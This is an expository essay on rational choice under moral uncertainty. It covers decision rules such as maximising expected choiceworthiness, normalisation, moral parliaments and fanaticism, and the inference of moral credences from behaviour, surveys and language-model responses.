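When an observer's methods work, they give him one set of weights for Nadia, which settles every conflict between her principles. If a relative counts three times as much as a stranger, a gain of 2 for a relative always outweighs a gain of 5 for a stranger. Nadia may act on that trade-off every Saturday and still doubt that it is right. A single set of weights cannot represent her doubt, but credences in different moral theories can. She might give a credence of 0.6 to a theory on which people owe more to their families and 0.4 to one on which everyone counts equally, and revise both when she hears a good argument.

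### What an answer would be worth

Suppose an act scores 10 if theory A is correct and −10 if theory B is correct, while not acting scores 0 either way. Before choosing, Nadia can make an inquiry that will reveal which theory is correct but lower her score by 1.

If she puts a fixed weight of one half on each theory, the act is worth 0. The inquiry can't change her weights, so the act would still be worth 0 afterwards and she would have paid 1 for nothing. If she instead has a credence of one half in each theory, the act is again worth 0, but the inquiry lets her act if A is correct and hold back if B is:

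$$\text{fixed weights:}\quad 0 - 1 = -1 \qquad\qquad \text{credences:}\quad 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 - 1 = 4$$

With a credence of $p$ in theory A, inquiring first is worth $10p - 1$ and acting at once is worth $20p - 10$, so inquiring is her best choice whenever $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.9. At even credences, an inquiry that identified the correct theory only 80% of the time would still be worth 2, and she would break even at 60%.

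Fixed weights suit someone who is certain that both considerations matter and that they matter equally. She can conclude that the act is worth 0, and she has nothing left to find out. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that many people are entitled to such certainty, because moral arguments are difficult and equally thoughtful people disagree about them. They also allow a "theory" to be a view on a single question, such as whether killing is worse than letting die. So Nadia could divide her credence between two sets of weights, one that counts relatives three times as much as strangers and one that counts everyone equally. She would still be using weights, but she would accept that she could be wrong about them.

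The calculation assumes that theory A's 10, theory B's −10 and the value lost by inquiring are on the same scale. If a point on theory B's scale mattered a hundred times as much as a point on theory A's, acting at once would be worth −495 instead of 0.

### Four ways to choose

A person often has to act on the credences she has because no inquiry will settle the matter in time. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) describes a lottery winner, here called Nadia, who wants to do the right thing with the money. She can give it to a very effective malaria charity or to her family. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory and 0.6 in one that gives her special obligations to her relatives.

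The table uses Makins's numbers for these two options and adds a third, which is to give the relatives enough to be secure and the rest to the charity. Each score is an option's choiceworthiness, meaning how strongly a theory favours it.

| Option | Impartial theory | Family theory | Expected choiceworthiness | Total after variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the charity | 1,000 | 40 | 424 | −0.43 |
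| Divide the money | 700 | 57 | 314 | 0.44 |
| All to her family | 10 | 60 | 40 | −0.02 |

If Nadia acts on the likeliest theory, she gives everything to her family. This rule needs no common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake. It also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she notices that the family theory comes in two versions that differ only on distant cousins, and gives each a credence of 0.3. The impartial theory is now the likeliest, so she has to give everything to the charity, even though both versions still favor giving everything to her family. MacAskill and colleagues raise this problem and discuss a solution by the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who count two theories as one only if the chooser is certain she will never face a case in which they disagree. But then nobody has much credence in any one theory. Someone with a credence of 2% in utilitarianism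 and 1% in each of 98 versions of a rival theory would have to follow utilitarianism even when she was 98% sure that it gave the wrong answer.

She could instead choose the act that is most likely to be right, whichever theories support it. That solves the counting problem, but MacAskill and colleagues argue against it with the case of a doctor who has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and half each would bring both to 49. The doctor thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, so it has no chance of being the right act. Yet its expected score is 73.5, against 50 for either alternative, and it is the only option that doesn't risk doing something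 seriously wrong.

The rule that recommends splitting the vial is to maximise expected choiceworthiness:

$$EC(a) = \sum_T P(T)\, c_T(a)$$

Here $P(T)$ is the credence in theory $T$ and $c_T(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of act $a$ under $T$. By this rule, Nadia gives everything to the charity. The rule's defenders argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. Makins compares it to wearing a seatbelt, which makes sense even though a crash is unlikely, and notes that we don't use one decision theory for the weather and another for elections. The philosopher Zanetti is less convinced, because risk analysts already treat uncertainty due to chance differently from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

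MacAskill and colleagues recommend this rule when theories share a scale. For theories that measure differences between options but share no scale, they propose variance normalisation. It subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\frac{c_T(a) - \mu_T}{\sigma_T}$$

In Nadia's case, the standard deviation is 414 for the impartial theory and only 8.8 for the family theory. After normalisation, the theories differ in influence only because of her credences, and she divides the money. An older proposal by Ted Lockhart, which Zanetti describes, gives every theory the same minimum and maximum instead. With a range from 0 to 1, dividing the money scores 0.79, giving it to the family scores 0.60, and giving it to the charity scores 0.40.

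In a moral parliament, an idea that Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed in 2021, imaginary delegates represent moral theories in proportion to a person's credence in each. Nadia's parliament would have six delegates for the family theory and four for the impartial one. If the majority decided, all the money would go to her family. But suppose that delegates who failed to agree would draw lots, with a 60% chance for the family and 40% for the charity. On the impartial theory, the lottery would be worth 406 and dividing the money is worth 700. On the family theory, the lottery would be worth 52 and dividing the money is worth 57. All ten delegates should therefore agree to divide it, and nobody has to compare points on the two theories' scales. But Nadia's credences don't determine which procedure her parliament should use, and the choice of procedure changes the result.

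### Trolleys on a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built rules like these into programs that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. The designer sets the credences in advance, perhaps from her own beliefs or from a survey. If the theories share a scale, the reward is the sum of their scores, each multiplied by the credence in that theory. A program with that reward and unchanging credences is in the same position as the agent with fixed weights, and would assign the inquiry a value of −1. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest future research on letting a program revise its own credences. They also show that a designer can change the credences without retraining the program, if it has trained with many different credences.

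They also tested two rules for theories with no common scale. In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory and has a limited budget of votes, which it can cast for or against each action. Votes count in proportion to the theory's credence, and each program learns to use its budget to best serve its own theory. The other rule adapts variance normalisation to sequences of decisions. It divides a theory's scores by their typical spread across all the situations encountered, so a situation with unusually high stakes can still have more influence.

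In the simplest test, a runaway trolley is heading for $X$ people, and the program can divert it towards one person. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory judges acts by rules, and its score counts only harm that the program causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, whether $X$ was small or large, because each side used its whole voting budget on its preferred action. When one budget had to cover two such decisions in a row, the programs learned to save votes if the first decision had low stakes. Variance normalisation responded to the stakes even with one decision.

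A harder test added a compromise:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| do nothing | $-X$ | 0 |

Neither theory ranks diverting the trolley first, but it avoids the worst result on either theory when $X$ is large. Nash voting never chose it, apart from a few stray results, but variance normalisation chose it whenever the two credences were fairly close.

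Variance normalisation failed a different test. Ecoffet and Lehman returned to the simple trolley and added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The program never chose this action, but adding it often made the program switch from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. A calculation for a single decision with five people on the track shows why. Without the doomsday action, diverting wins if the credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With it, the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores rises to 140, so the difference between one death and five almost disappears after normalisation, and diverting wins only if the credence is above 89%.

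Nash voting didn't have this problem. Ecoffet and Lehman relate the trade-off to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting rule without an element of chance can always respect unanimous preferences and always ignore irrelevant options, unless a single voter decides everything. The trolley tests are tiny artificial worlds with scores chosen by hand, so they show how the rules can go wrong but not how often they would in realistic decisions.

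### Theories that share no scale

Nadia gave everything to the charity when she maximised expected choiceworthiness, but that result depends on the units. If we multiply all the family theory's scores by 100, she should divide the money under the same rule. If we multiply them by 1,000, she should give everything to her family. Neither change affects the family theory's ranking of the options or the relative sizes of the differences between them. Makins points out that nothing in the theories themselves determines which units to use. "Choiceworthy" may also mean such different things in some theories that no conversion between their units makes sense. Other theories have no units at all. For example, the Ten Commandments forbid coveting and require people to keep the Sabbath, but they don't specify how much worse it is to break one commandment than another.

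MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can compare some theories and can use normalisation or voting rules for the rest. In their example, Rebecca is unsure whether a good life consists in pleasure or in self-realisation. She can choose a life of pure pleasure, a life of study and seclusion, or a life with nearly as much of both, giving up only one cocktail and one morning of contemplation. The third life seems clearly best, although an earlier philosopher had listed pleasure and self-realisation as goods that obviously can't be compared. Rebecca doesn't need an exact rate of exchange between the two goods because the third life is best at almost any rate, whereas Nadia's best option changes with the rate.

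Makins proposes that Nadia ask how much she would want an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. Her answers would all be on the scale of her own desires, and she could give them even for the Ten Commandments. But the result depends on what she happens to want. If she would hardly care about strangers even if the impartial theory were true, that theory would have little influence on her choice, however high her credence in it. That may be acceptable in an account of rational choice, but it leaves open how much she ought to care.

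### Small credences and enormous stakes

Even with a common scale, a theory that almost nobody believes can decide everything. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. The room on the right contains one collapsed person. The room on the left has four residents, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. A utilitarian theory scores the left room −1 and the right −2. A deontological theory treats helping a person in plain sight as a nearly absolute duty, and scores the left room −10,000 and the right −1,000. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in the utilitarian theory and 0.01 in the deontological one:

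$$\text{left:}\quad 0.99 \times (-1) + 0.01 \times (-10{,}000) = -100.99$$

$$\text{right:}\quad 0.99 \times (-2) + 0.01 \times (-1{,}000) = -11.98$$

The robot goes right. It would do so at any credence in the deontological theory above about 1 in 9,000, because the rooms differ by 9,000 points on that theory and by one point on the other.

Szabo and colleagues call a decision rule fanatical at level $k$ if, whatever theories and acts we start with, we could add new theories with a total credence of at most $k$ that alone would determine the ranking of the acts. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however small, because a theory with a tiny credence can still determine the ranking if the differences between its scores are large enough.

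They propose two less fanatical rules. One discards the highest and lowest scores for each act, up to a fixed share of the total credence on each side, and averages the rest. If the share is 10%, the robot ignores the deontological theory and goes left. Extreme theories can dominate the result only if their total credence exceeds the discarded share. The other rule uses the median score, weighted by credence, and is never fanatical. But the median ignores every other theory once one has a credence above one half. With a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favors her family, Nadia would give them everything, however many lives the charity could save. Makins describes sensitivity to stakes and domination by unlikely theories as two aspects of the same thing, and these rules reduce the domination only by also reducing the sensitivity to stakes.

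Whether the robot made a mistake depends partly on what its credences represent. Szabo and colleagues treat them as a measure of support in society, and it seems undemocratic for a theory with 1% support to overrule one with 99%. If the 0.01 is instead a degree of belief that the duty is that important, the choice looks more like wearing a seatbelt, a precaution against an unlikely but serious harm. In that case, it matters a great deal whether there are good grounds for the figure of −10,000. Szabo and colleagues based their figures on the scores in similar examples and leave open how such scores should be obtained.

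### Uncertainty about the rule

Nadia now has several decision rules and may not know which one is correct. She could give each rule a credence, but she would need a further rule to combine them, and she might be uncertain about that one too. Weatherson and Harman, philosophers sceptical of moral uncertainty, have discussed this regress.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that someone can be uncertain at any given level without being uncertain at every level. The first level is uncertainty about morality, and each later level is uncertainty about how to handle the one before it. People can hardly think about the fourth. They suggest that a person should stop at the first level where she isn't uncertain and follow the rule she finds there. They admit that this gives no answer to someone who is uncertain at every level, but they argue that every account of rational choice has the same difficulty,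 because people can also doubt what makes a choice rational.

Zanetti makes the more practical suggestion that a morally uncertain person could look for a decision that works reasonably well across many methods of normalisation, as scientists sometimes do across models when they can't agree on one. Dividing the money does well by that test, ranking first under variance normalisation and Lockhart's rule, and second when Nadia maximises expected choiceworthiness with the original numbers. Zanetti's approach would also discard many options that look good only because of an unlikely theory with huge stakes, since their value changes so much from one method to another.

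### Does moral uncertainty affect what one ought to do?

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject the whole project. They hold that what Nadia ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, not on her credences. If the family theory is true, she ought to give the money to her family, however unsure she is.

Weatherson argues that a good person cares about things like helping the needy and keeping promises. In his view, caring about doing the right thing as such, whatever it turns out to be, is a kind of fetish. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both. Discovering that something she does is wrong should move her to care about whatever makes it wrong. They also note that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or free riding. Someone who does that is already letting moral uncertainty influence her choice.

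Weatherson also argues from self-interest. In his example, Bob is fairly sure that seeing beautiful things doesn't make his life better, and he knows he won't enjoy the art in a nearby gallery. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake if he walks straight home. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a visit would take up time Bob could enjoy in some other way. If two routes home were equally easy and only one passed great architecture, they think he should take that one, because there is a small chance that beauty is good for him.

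Harman argues that moral ignorance is no excuse, because a person who believes that a wrong act is required cares too little about the features that make it wrong. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse, and that Hitler would be to blame even if he was certain he was right. But they think the doctor deserves praise for splitting the vial, even though she knows that doing so is slightly wrong, because she has considered all the evidence she could get and is trying to avoid a grave wrong.

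The value of inquiry is a harder problem for Weatherson and Harman. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that the doctor could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, explaining what she will conclude about chimpanzees after long reflection. Buying the letter seems sensible. But the best act is to keep the $5 and give the vial to Anne if chimpanzees don't matter, or to Charlotte if they do. Inquiry is never the best option for Nadia either. If theory A is correct, acting at once scores 10 and inquiring first scores 9. If B is correct, not acting scores 0 and inquiring scores −1. Someone who thinks we ought simply to do what the true theory requires therefore has to say that neither the doctor nor Nadia ought to inquire.

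Weatherson and Harman could accept this and add that inquiring is still the rational thing to do. MacAskill and colleagues would have little reason to object, since they call such choices "appropriate" in order to leave open whether the standard is moral or rational. The remaining dispute is largely about the word "ought". Nadia can't use the advice to follow the true theory until she knows which theory is true.

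### When credences depend on the act

All these rules apply the same credences to every option. *Accounting for Context* (June 2026) lets credences vary between options. Its robot in the burning hospital has too little time and computing power to predict distant consequences well, so the paper lowers the credence in a theory for any act whose score under that theory relies on such predictions.

In one example, the robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which always calculates consequences. It has 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which follows a rule where it has one and calculates only where it doesn't. There is a rule about saving lives that applies to the patient, but none about saving insulin. After the adjustment, two-level utilitarianism has much more influence on the score for the patient:

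| Act | Act utilitarianism: score (credence) | Two-level utilitarianism: score (credence) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| save the insulin | 1 (0.60) | 4 (0.40) | 2.20 |
| rescue the patient | 0 (0.13) | 3 (0.87) | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the insulin by one point, yet the robot rescues the patient. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one act above another whenever every theory does. The article proves that such violations can occur under a broad class of decision rules and adjustments, including maximising expected choiceworthiness with either of the two adjustments it proposes.

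The article defends the result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It cites Berkeley's admissions figures, where women were admitted at a higher rate than men in several departments but at a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. In the robot's case, the theory that gives low scores has the larger credence for the insulin, and the theory that gives high scores has the larger credence for the patient.

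The comparison explains the reversal but doesn't justify it. With the original credences for both acts, the insulin scores higher, 2.2 to 1.2. The reversal also depends on where two-level utilitarianism sets its zero. Subtracting 3 from both of its scores leaves the difference between the acts unchanged, but the insulin then scores higher, 1 to 0, even with the adjusted credences. To defend the choice of the patient, one would have to show that the zero isn't arbitrary.

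The adjustment also changes what a credence means, because the article uses it to measure how well a theory is suited to judging a particular act. If a credence is instead a degree of belief that a theory is correct, the same theory can't have a credence of 0.40 for one room and 0.87 for the other at the same time. The robot's uncertainty is about how many people the insulin would save. It could represent that as ordinary uncertainty about consequences and keep the same moral credences for both rooms.

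### Theories missing from the list

Credences can also make Nadia too confident. If her credences in theories A and B sum to one, she gives no credence to any other theory. Suppose the correct theory is a third one that she hasn't considered, on which acting scores −100 and not acting scores 0. Her inquiry compares only A with B and is equally likely to support either. She expects the inquiry to be worth 4, but there is a 50% chance that she will become certain of A and act, so her plan is worth −51 on the correct theory. The neighbour made the same mistake when he was sure she was impartial because he had never thought of promises.

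Zanetti notes that scientists distinguish doubt about the value of a parameter from doubt about whether a model includes all the relevant variables. Credences over a short list express doubt about which theory on the list is correct, but not about whether the list is complete. Nadia could reserve some credence for theories she hasn't thought of, as with the catch-all hypothesis, though she would have to guess how an unknown theory would score her options. Research cited by MacAskill and colleagues suggests that the reserve shouldn't be very small, since people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time.

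## Can probabilities over moral theories be learned from behaviour?

Nadia's credences have so far been given as part of the example. Her neighbour would have to infer them, and he mostly sees whom people help. Suppose he records 100 occasions when people in his town could help either a relative or a stranger, and they helped the relative 60 times. He might conclude that people there have a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours family, but at least four explanations fit this record.

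It may be that 60% of the town always help relatives, 40% always help strangers, and nobody has any doubts. Or everyone may have a credence of 0.6 in the family theory and 0.4 in the impartial one. Or everyone may be certain that both family and the size of the benefit matter, and trade them off at a fixed rate that favoured the relative in 60 cases. Or everyone may slightly prefer to help relatives but choose erratically.

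Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness makes the same choice every time she faces the same options, whether her credence in a theory is 0.6 or 0.9. Dividing her credence 60/40 between two theories therefore doesn't by itself split her choices 60/40. Her choices vary only if the stakes vary, or if she follows whichever theory convinces her that day.

More data could narrow down the explanations:

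| Explanation | Same dilemma again | Offer of reliable moral advice | Good argument for the impartial theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| two kinds of people, all certain | same choice | pays nothing | no change |
| divided credence, maximises expected choiceworthiness | same choice | pays if the advice could change her choice | may switch wherever the theories disagree |
| divided credence, follows the theory that convinces her that day | same choice about 52% of the time | may pay | helps strangers more often |
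| fixed trade-off | same choice | pays nothing | no change |
| noise | same choice about 52% of the time | pays nothing | no change |

None of these tests is conclusive. People may remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent. Someone may pay for advice because she wants reassurance or an excuse, or refuse it because she distrusts the adviser. An argument can also change what a person cares about without changing what she believes, for instance if it includes a vivid description of a stranger's suffering. The tests are more useful together, because erratic behaviour does not easily explain why someone would pay for advice, follow it and apply it to new cases.

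### Sorting people into types

If the town contains different kinds of people, a finite mixture model can find them. It assumes that the population consists of a few types, each with its own weights and noise. It then infers the types and their shares of the population together, by looking for the values that make everyone's choices most probable:

$$P(\text{all choices}) = \prod_i \sum_k \varphi_k\, P(\text{person } i\text{'s choices} \mid \theta_k)$$

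Here $\varphi_k$ is the share of people who are type $k$, and $\theta_k$ contains that type's weights and noise. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular person belongs to each type.

Suppose one type helps relatives 90% of the time and the other does so 10% of the time. A 60/40 split would then require 62.5% of the town to be the first type. If each person chooses only once, the neighbour can't distinguish this town from one where everyone helps relatives 60% of the time. If each person faces the same dilemma twice, people in the mixed town would repeat their choice 82% of the time, compared with 52% in the uniform town. After ten choices, he can easily classify most people. If someone helped relatives eight times out of ten, the odds that they belong to the first type are nearly 900,000 to 1.

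The approach can also reveal motives other than concern for outcomes. van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, looked for people who ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. They gave players this utility function, in which every term is an expected value:

$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi - \alpha\,(\text{amount behind}) - \beta\,(\text{amount ahead}) + \kappa\,\pi^{*}$$

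The player's own payoff is $\pi$, and $\pi^{*}$ is what she would get if the other player used the same strategy as she does. The weight $\kappa$ measures what the researchers call Kantian morality. They show that dictator games can't separate Kantian morality from altruism, because giving helps the recipient and is also what the player would want if she were the recipient.

A game with two moves can separate them. In one of their examples, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or invest. If she invests, the second player can keep 90 and leave her 10, or give some back so that both get $R$. Suppose she is certain that the other player would keep the 90. Then $R$ can't affect what she gets, and she will ignore it if she cares only about outcomes. But suppose she has a $\kappa$ of 0.25 and would give some back if she were the second player. Investing loses her 20 points, which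 count for 0.75 each, or 15 in total. If both players would invest when moving first and give back when moving second, she would get $R$ instead of 30 in either role. This is worth $0.25 \times 2 \times 20 = 10$ at $R = 50$, which is less than the 15 she loses, so she invests only when $R$ is higher, such as at $R = 70$, where it is worth 20.

In the experiment, 136 people at Tilburg University each played 18 games. They chose what to do in both roles and said what they expected others to do. The main analysis covers 112 of them, excluding those with extreme estimates. The table shows the results with two types, then the results from the same data without the Kantian term in the utility function.

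| | Share of people | Dislike of being behind, $\alpha$ | Dislike of being ahead, $\beta$ | Kantian weight, $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Type 2 | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Type 1, no Kantian term | 61% | 0.03 | 0.44 | – |
| Type 2, no Kantian term | 39% | 0.06 | 0.08 | – |

Omitting the Kantian term hardly changes each type's share, but it makes people seem to mind being behind much less and being ahead more. This is because the weights on being behind and being ahead now have to account for choices that the Kantian term explained before. Omitting the term barely reduced accuracy when the researchers predicted each game from the other 17. The two-type model was right 53.9% of the time with the term and 53.2% without it, compared with 20.8% for random guessing. Including the term did improve the fit to the full data, even after a penalty for the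 extra parameters.

The number of types is also uncertain. One criterion favoured two types and another favoured three, with shares of 48%, 17% and 36%. The weights depend on how people are assumed to value money. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed that each extra point is worth less than the one before, the Kantian weights rose to 0.23 and 0.17, and the second type appeared to enjoy being ahead.

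A type's weights are easier to estimate than an individual's. Every type had a Kantian weight of about 0.1, but only 21 of the 112 people had a Kantian weight in their best individual model, perhaps because 18 games are too few to detect it. *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* reports a similar advantage for a model with three types. People's types were stable over time, and estimating each person's weights separately added little or nothing to the model's predictions.

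Sorting people into types still doesn't show whether anyone is uncertain. If we ignore $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the utility function gives a weight of 0.9 to self-interest and 0.1 to a Kantian principle. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in a Kantian theory could have the same utility function. van Leeuwen and Alger interpret $\kappa$ as a weight, but the choices would be the same if it were a credence.

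### Separating credences from value scales

This ambiguity remains even if the observer knows that the person is uncertain about morality. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, each theory affects her choice only through the product $P(T)\,c_T(a)$, her credence in the theory multiplied by the score it gives the action. Halving the credence and doubling the score leaves the product unchanged.

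In the lottery example, Nadia has a credence of 0.4 in the impartial theory and 0.6 in the family theory. Another winner might have a credence of only 0.1 in the impartial theory, but think that all its differences in value are six times as large, relative to the family theory's, as Nadia thinks they are. The odds between the theories are six times lower and the stakes six times higher, so the two winners would always choose alike. They would also pay the same for advice, because its benefits and its price both depend on credence multiplied by stakes. They would still choose alike after hearing the same argument, if they agreed on its strength. A winner's responses to advice and arguments can therefore show that she is uncertain without showing how uncertain she is.

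Credences in ordinary facts are easier to measure than credences in moral theories. If someone will pay up to £3 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, her credence in rain is about 0.3, because £10 is worth roughly the same to her in either weather. Representation theorems make this reasoning exact by stating conditions under which a person's preferences fit some set of probabilities and utilities. The classic theorems separate the two by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever turns out to be true. That assumption fails for moral theories because they assign different values to the same things. Also, nobody could settle a bet on which moral theory is correct.

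Stefan Riedener has proved a representation theorem for maximising expected moral value, and uses it to explain what it means to compare value across theories. Roughly, if a person's rankings of options under moral uncertainty are consistent enough, they imply an exchange rate between the theories. But an observer can't calculate that rate from choices without already knowing the person's credences in the theories, or calculate the credences without knowing the rate.

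He could find one of them, the exchange rate between the theories, by asking a hypothetical question. Suppose Nadia says that if she thought the two theories equally likely, she would accept a loss of one point on the impartial theory for a gain of one point on the family theory. The exchange rate is then one to one. If in real choices she accepts the same loss for a gain of only two thirds of a point, her actual odds must be 3 to 2 in favour of the family theory, so her credence in it is 0.6. But the method relies on what she says she would do in a situation that is hard to imagine, and assumes that she maximises expected choiceworthiness.

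The assumption that a person maximises expected value is not specific enough when the person is uncertain about the facts as well as about morality. Franz Dietrich and Brian Jabarian have shown that there are then several ways to maximise expected value, which treat risk differently and can recommend different choices. An observer who assumes the wrong one will misinterpret what the person does.

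Some moral theories may also share no scale, in which case there is no exchange rate between them to find. *Against Moral Hedging* offers a counterexample to maximising expected moral value, and suggests that the rule fails because comparisons between theories are meaningless. If so, better data would not help an observer find the exchange rate, because none exists.

### Does moral confidence behave like probability?

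Researchers can ask people how confident they are in a moral judgment instead of inferring credences from choices. A person may be equally confident that lying to a friend for personal gain is wrong and that killing an innocent person is wrong, but think the killing is much worse. The philosopher Michael Smith calls the confidence "certitude" and the degree of wrongness "importance". They correspond roughly to credence and choiceworthiness, the two quantities that choices don't separate.

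Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril, in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*, tested whether certitude has the structure of a probability. If you are sure that a hot drink will be either tea or coffee, your degrees of belief in tea and in coffee should add up to one, but your desires for them need not, since you may want both very much. They therefore compared certitude with belief and desire, asking some people about a statement and others about its opposite, and checked how close the answers came to adding up to one.

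In the first study, with 389 participants, beliefs came closer to adding up than desires did, whether the subject was important or trivial. In the second, confidence in moral judgments resembled belief more than desire. In the third, desires came closer to adding up when the subject was moral, and they correlated with moral confidence. Cohen and colleagues had predicted this because they assumed that people often want what they judge to be right.

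These results support the use of probabilities to describe moral confidence, but they don't show that people multiply credence by value when they choose. They also come from comparing different people's answers, so they can't easily distinguish doubt from disagreement. If 60% of people were certain that an act was right and the other 40% were certain that it was wrong, the average confidence would be 0.6 that it was right and 0.4 that it was wrong. These averages would add up to one even though nobody had any doubt.

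In *Ethical decision-making under empirical and moral uncertainty*, Theisen, Germar and Funke propose that people facing moral uncertainty multiply their credence in a moral position by the value that position gives to an option. Researchers have to measure credence and value separately to test this proposal against its rivals, because choices alone provide only the product.

The meaning of such a measurement also depends on what moral judgments are. Cognitivists think they express beliefs, which would make certitude a degree of belief. Non-cognitivists think they express some other attitude, such as desire. Makins has suggested that certitude measures how far a person's moral desires conflict. If so, divided credence and a conflict between two values may not be separate explanations of the 60/40 split. Cohen and colleagues argue that this kind of view has trouble explaining why moral confidence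 adds up as belief does. *Reasoning with comparative moral judgements* argues on different grounds that we need degrees of moral belief to make sense of how people reason about which of two acts is better.

### Counting votes as credences

Some researchers have assigned credences to moral principles by counting the choices that fit them. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) uses the answers of 51,122 people who completed all 13 dilemmas on the Moral Machine. It defines six principles, including saving the most human lives, saving the most lives of any species, saving the most years of life and sparing people who cross legally. A person's score for each principle is the percentage of their choices that clearly fit it. The researchers treat these scores as credences, average them across participants, and use the averages to allocate 100 delegates in a moral parliament.

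The count can make a person with no doubts appear uncertain. Suppose someone always saves the most human lives. If this also saves the most lives across all species in eight of her 13 dilemmas, and spares people crossing legally in five, she scores 62% and 38% on two principles she doesn't hold. The scores depend on which dilemmas she saw and how the researchers defined the principles. The researchers acknowledge that forming credences well remains "notoriously difficult" and advise caution about using such systems.

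Asking people about their principles directly, through questionnaires, could avoid this. Seakgwa (2024), in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, built three questionnaires for a proposed system that lets users choose which moral theory a machine will follow. Most users don't know the philosophical vocabulary, so each questionnaire used simpler questions to assign them a theory. One used psychological scales, one used scenarios about values, and one used thought experiments. Users found all three acceptably easy to use, but none classified people accurately, not even the one based on established scales. The study had only 20 participants, too few to show that better tools would fail. Many people may also have no single preferred theory.

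Credences can also be based on surveys of experts. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, combined three language models trained on examples labelled as utilitarian, deontological or concerned with virtue. They gave the three theories equal credence because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for consequentialism (32%), deontology (31%) and virtue ethics (37%). Philosophers have thought about these theories more than most people have, but this method still treats the share of people who support a theory as a degree of belief in it.

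### When is agreement evidence about what is right?

Suppose 100 people consider whether Nadia ought to favour her family, and 60 say yes. Before hearing them, an onlooker thinks both answers equally likely. What credence he should have afterwards depends on how reliable they are and whether they reached their answers independently:

| What the onlooker assumes | Credence that she ought to favour her family |
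|---|---|
| 100 independent people, each right 60% of the time | 0.9997 |
| 100 independent people, each right 50% of the time | 0.5 |
| either all are right 60% of the time or all are right 40% of the time, equally likely | 0.5 |
| all repeat one of three independent teachers, who are right 60% of the time and split two to one | 0.6 |

In the first row, each of the 20 extra votes multiplies the odds by 1.5, which gives about 3,300 to 1. The third row describes someone who doesn't know whether people's moral judgments are better or worse than chance. The number of people who agree doesn't change his credence, because they would be equally likely to agree whether they were right or wrong. The credence matches the share of votes only in the last row, by coincidence.

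*Rational learners and metaethics* (Ayars and Nichols, 2020) argues that consensus can also help to show whether a moral claim is true for everyone or only relative to a culture or person. It reports experiments suggesting that people use consensus this way. Suppose ten cultures independently answer a yes-or-no moral question. If the question has one right answer, which each culture finds 90% of the time, at least nine will agree 74% of the time. If each culture instead settles on its own answer as if by tossing a coin, at least nine will agree only 2% of the time. Near-consensus would favour a single answer by 34 to 1, while an even split would favour relativism by about 165 to 1.

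That calculation also works only if the cultures' errors are independent. If evolution gave everyone the same bias in favour of relatives, the cultures would agree even if the bias had nothing to do with what is right. Moral realists, who think that moral truths don't depend on what anyone believes, therefore need a reason to think that people can detect those truths. The best evidence would come from people who started with different interests and traditions but were persuaded by the same arguments.

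Agreement matters more directly to anti-realists who think that what is right for a community is whatever its members would accept after reflection. Their remaining uncertainty is about facts, such as whether a survey's sample was representative or whether people would change their minds if they knew more. But a 60/40 split also raises the question of whether a bare majority is enough to settle what is right. Anti-realists who think that moral judgments only express attitudes will take the survey as evidence of those attitudes and deny that there is any further fact about who is correct.

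### What language models' answers measure

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, which nobody could do with Nadia. Shi and Scherrer ran an early survey of this kind on 28 models in May 2023, which they summarise in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024). They used about 1,400 scenarios, half with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and half without one, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life. They worded each question in three ways and presented the two options in both orders.

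They measured certainty, which is how reliably a model gives the same answer to one wording, separately from consistency, which is how far its answers agree across wordings. For example, a model that always picks the first option is perfectly certain, yet its answers split 50/50 when the order of the options changes. That split comes from the layout of the question, a fifth explanation that the neighbour didn't need to consider.

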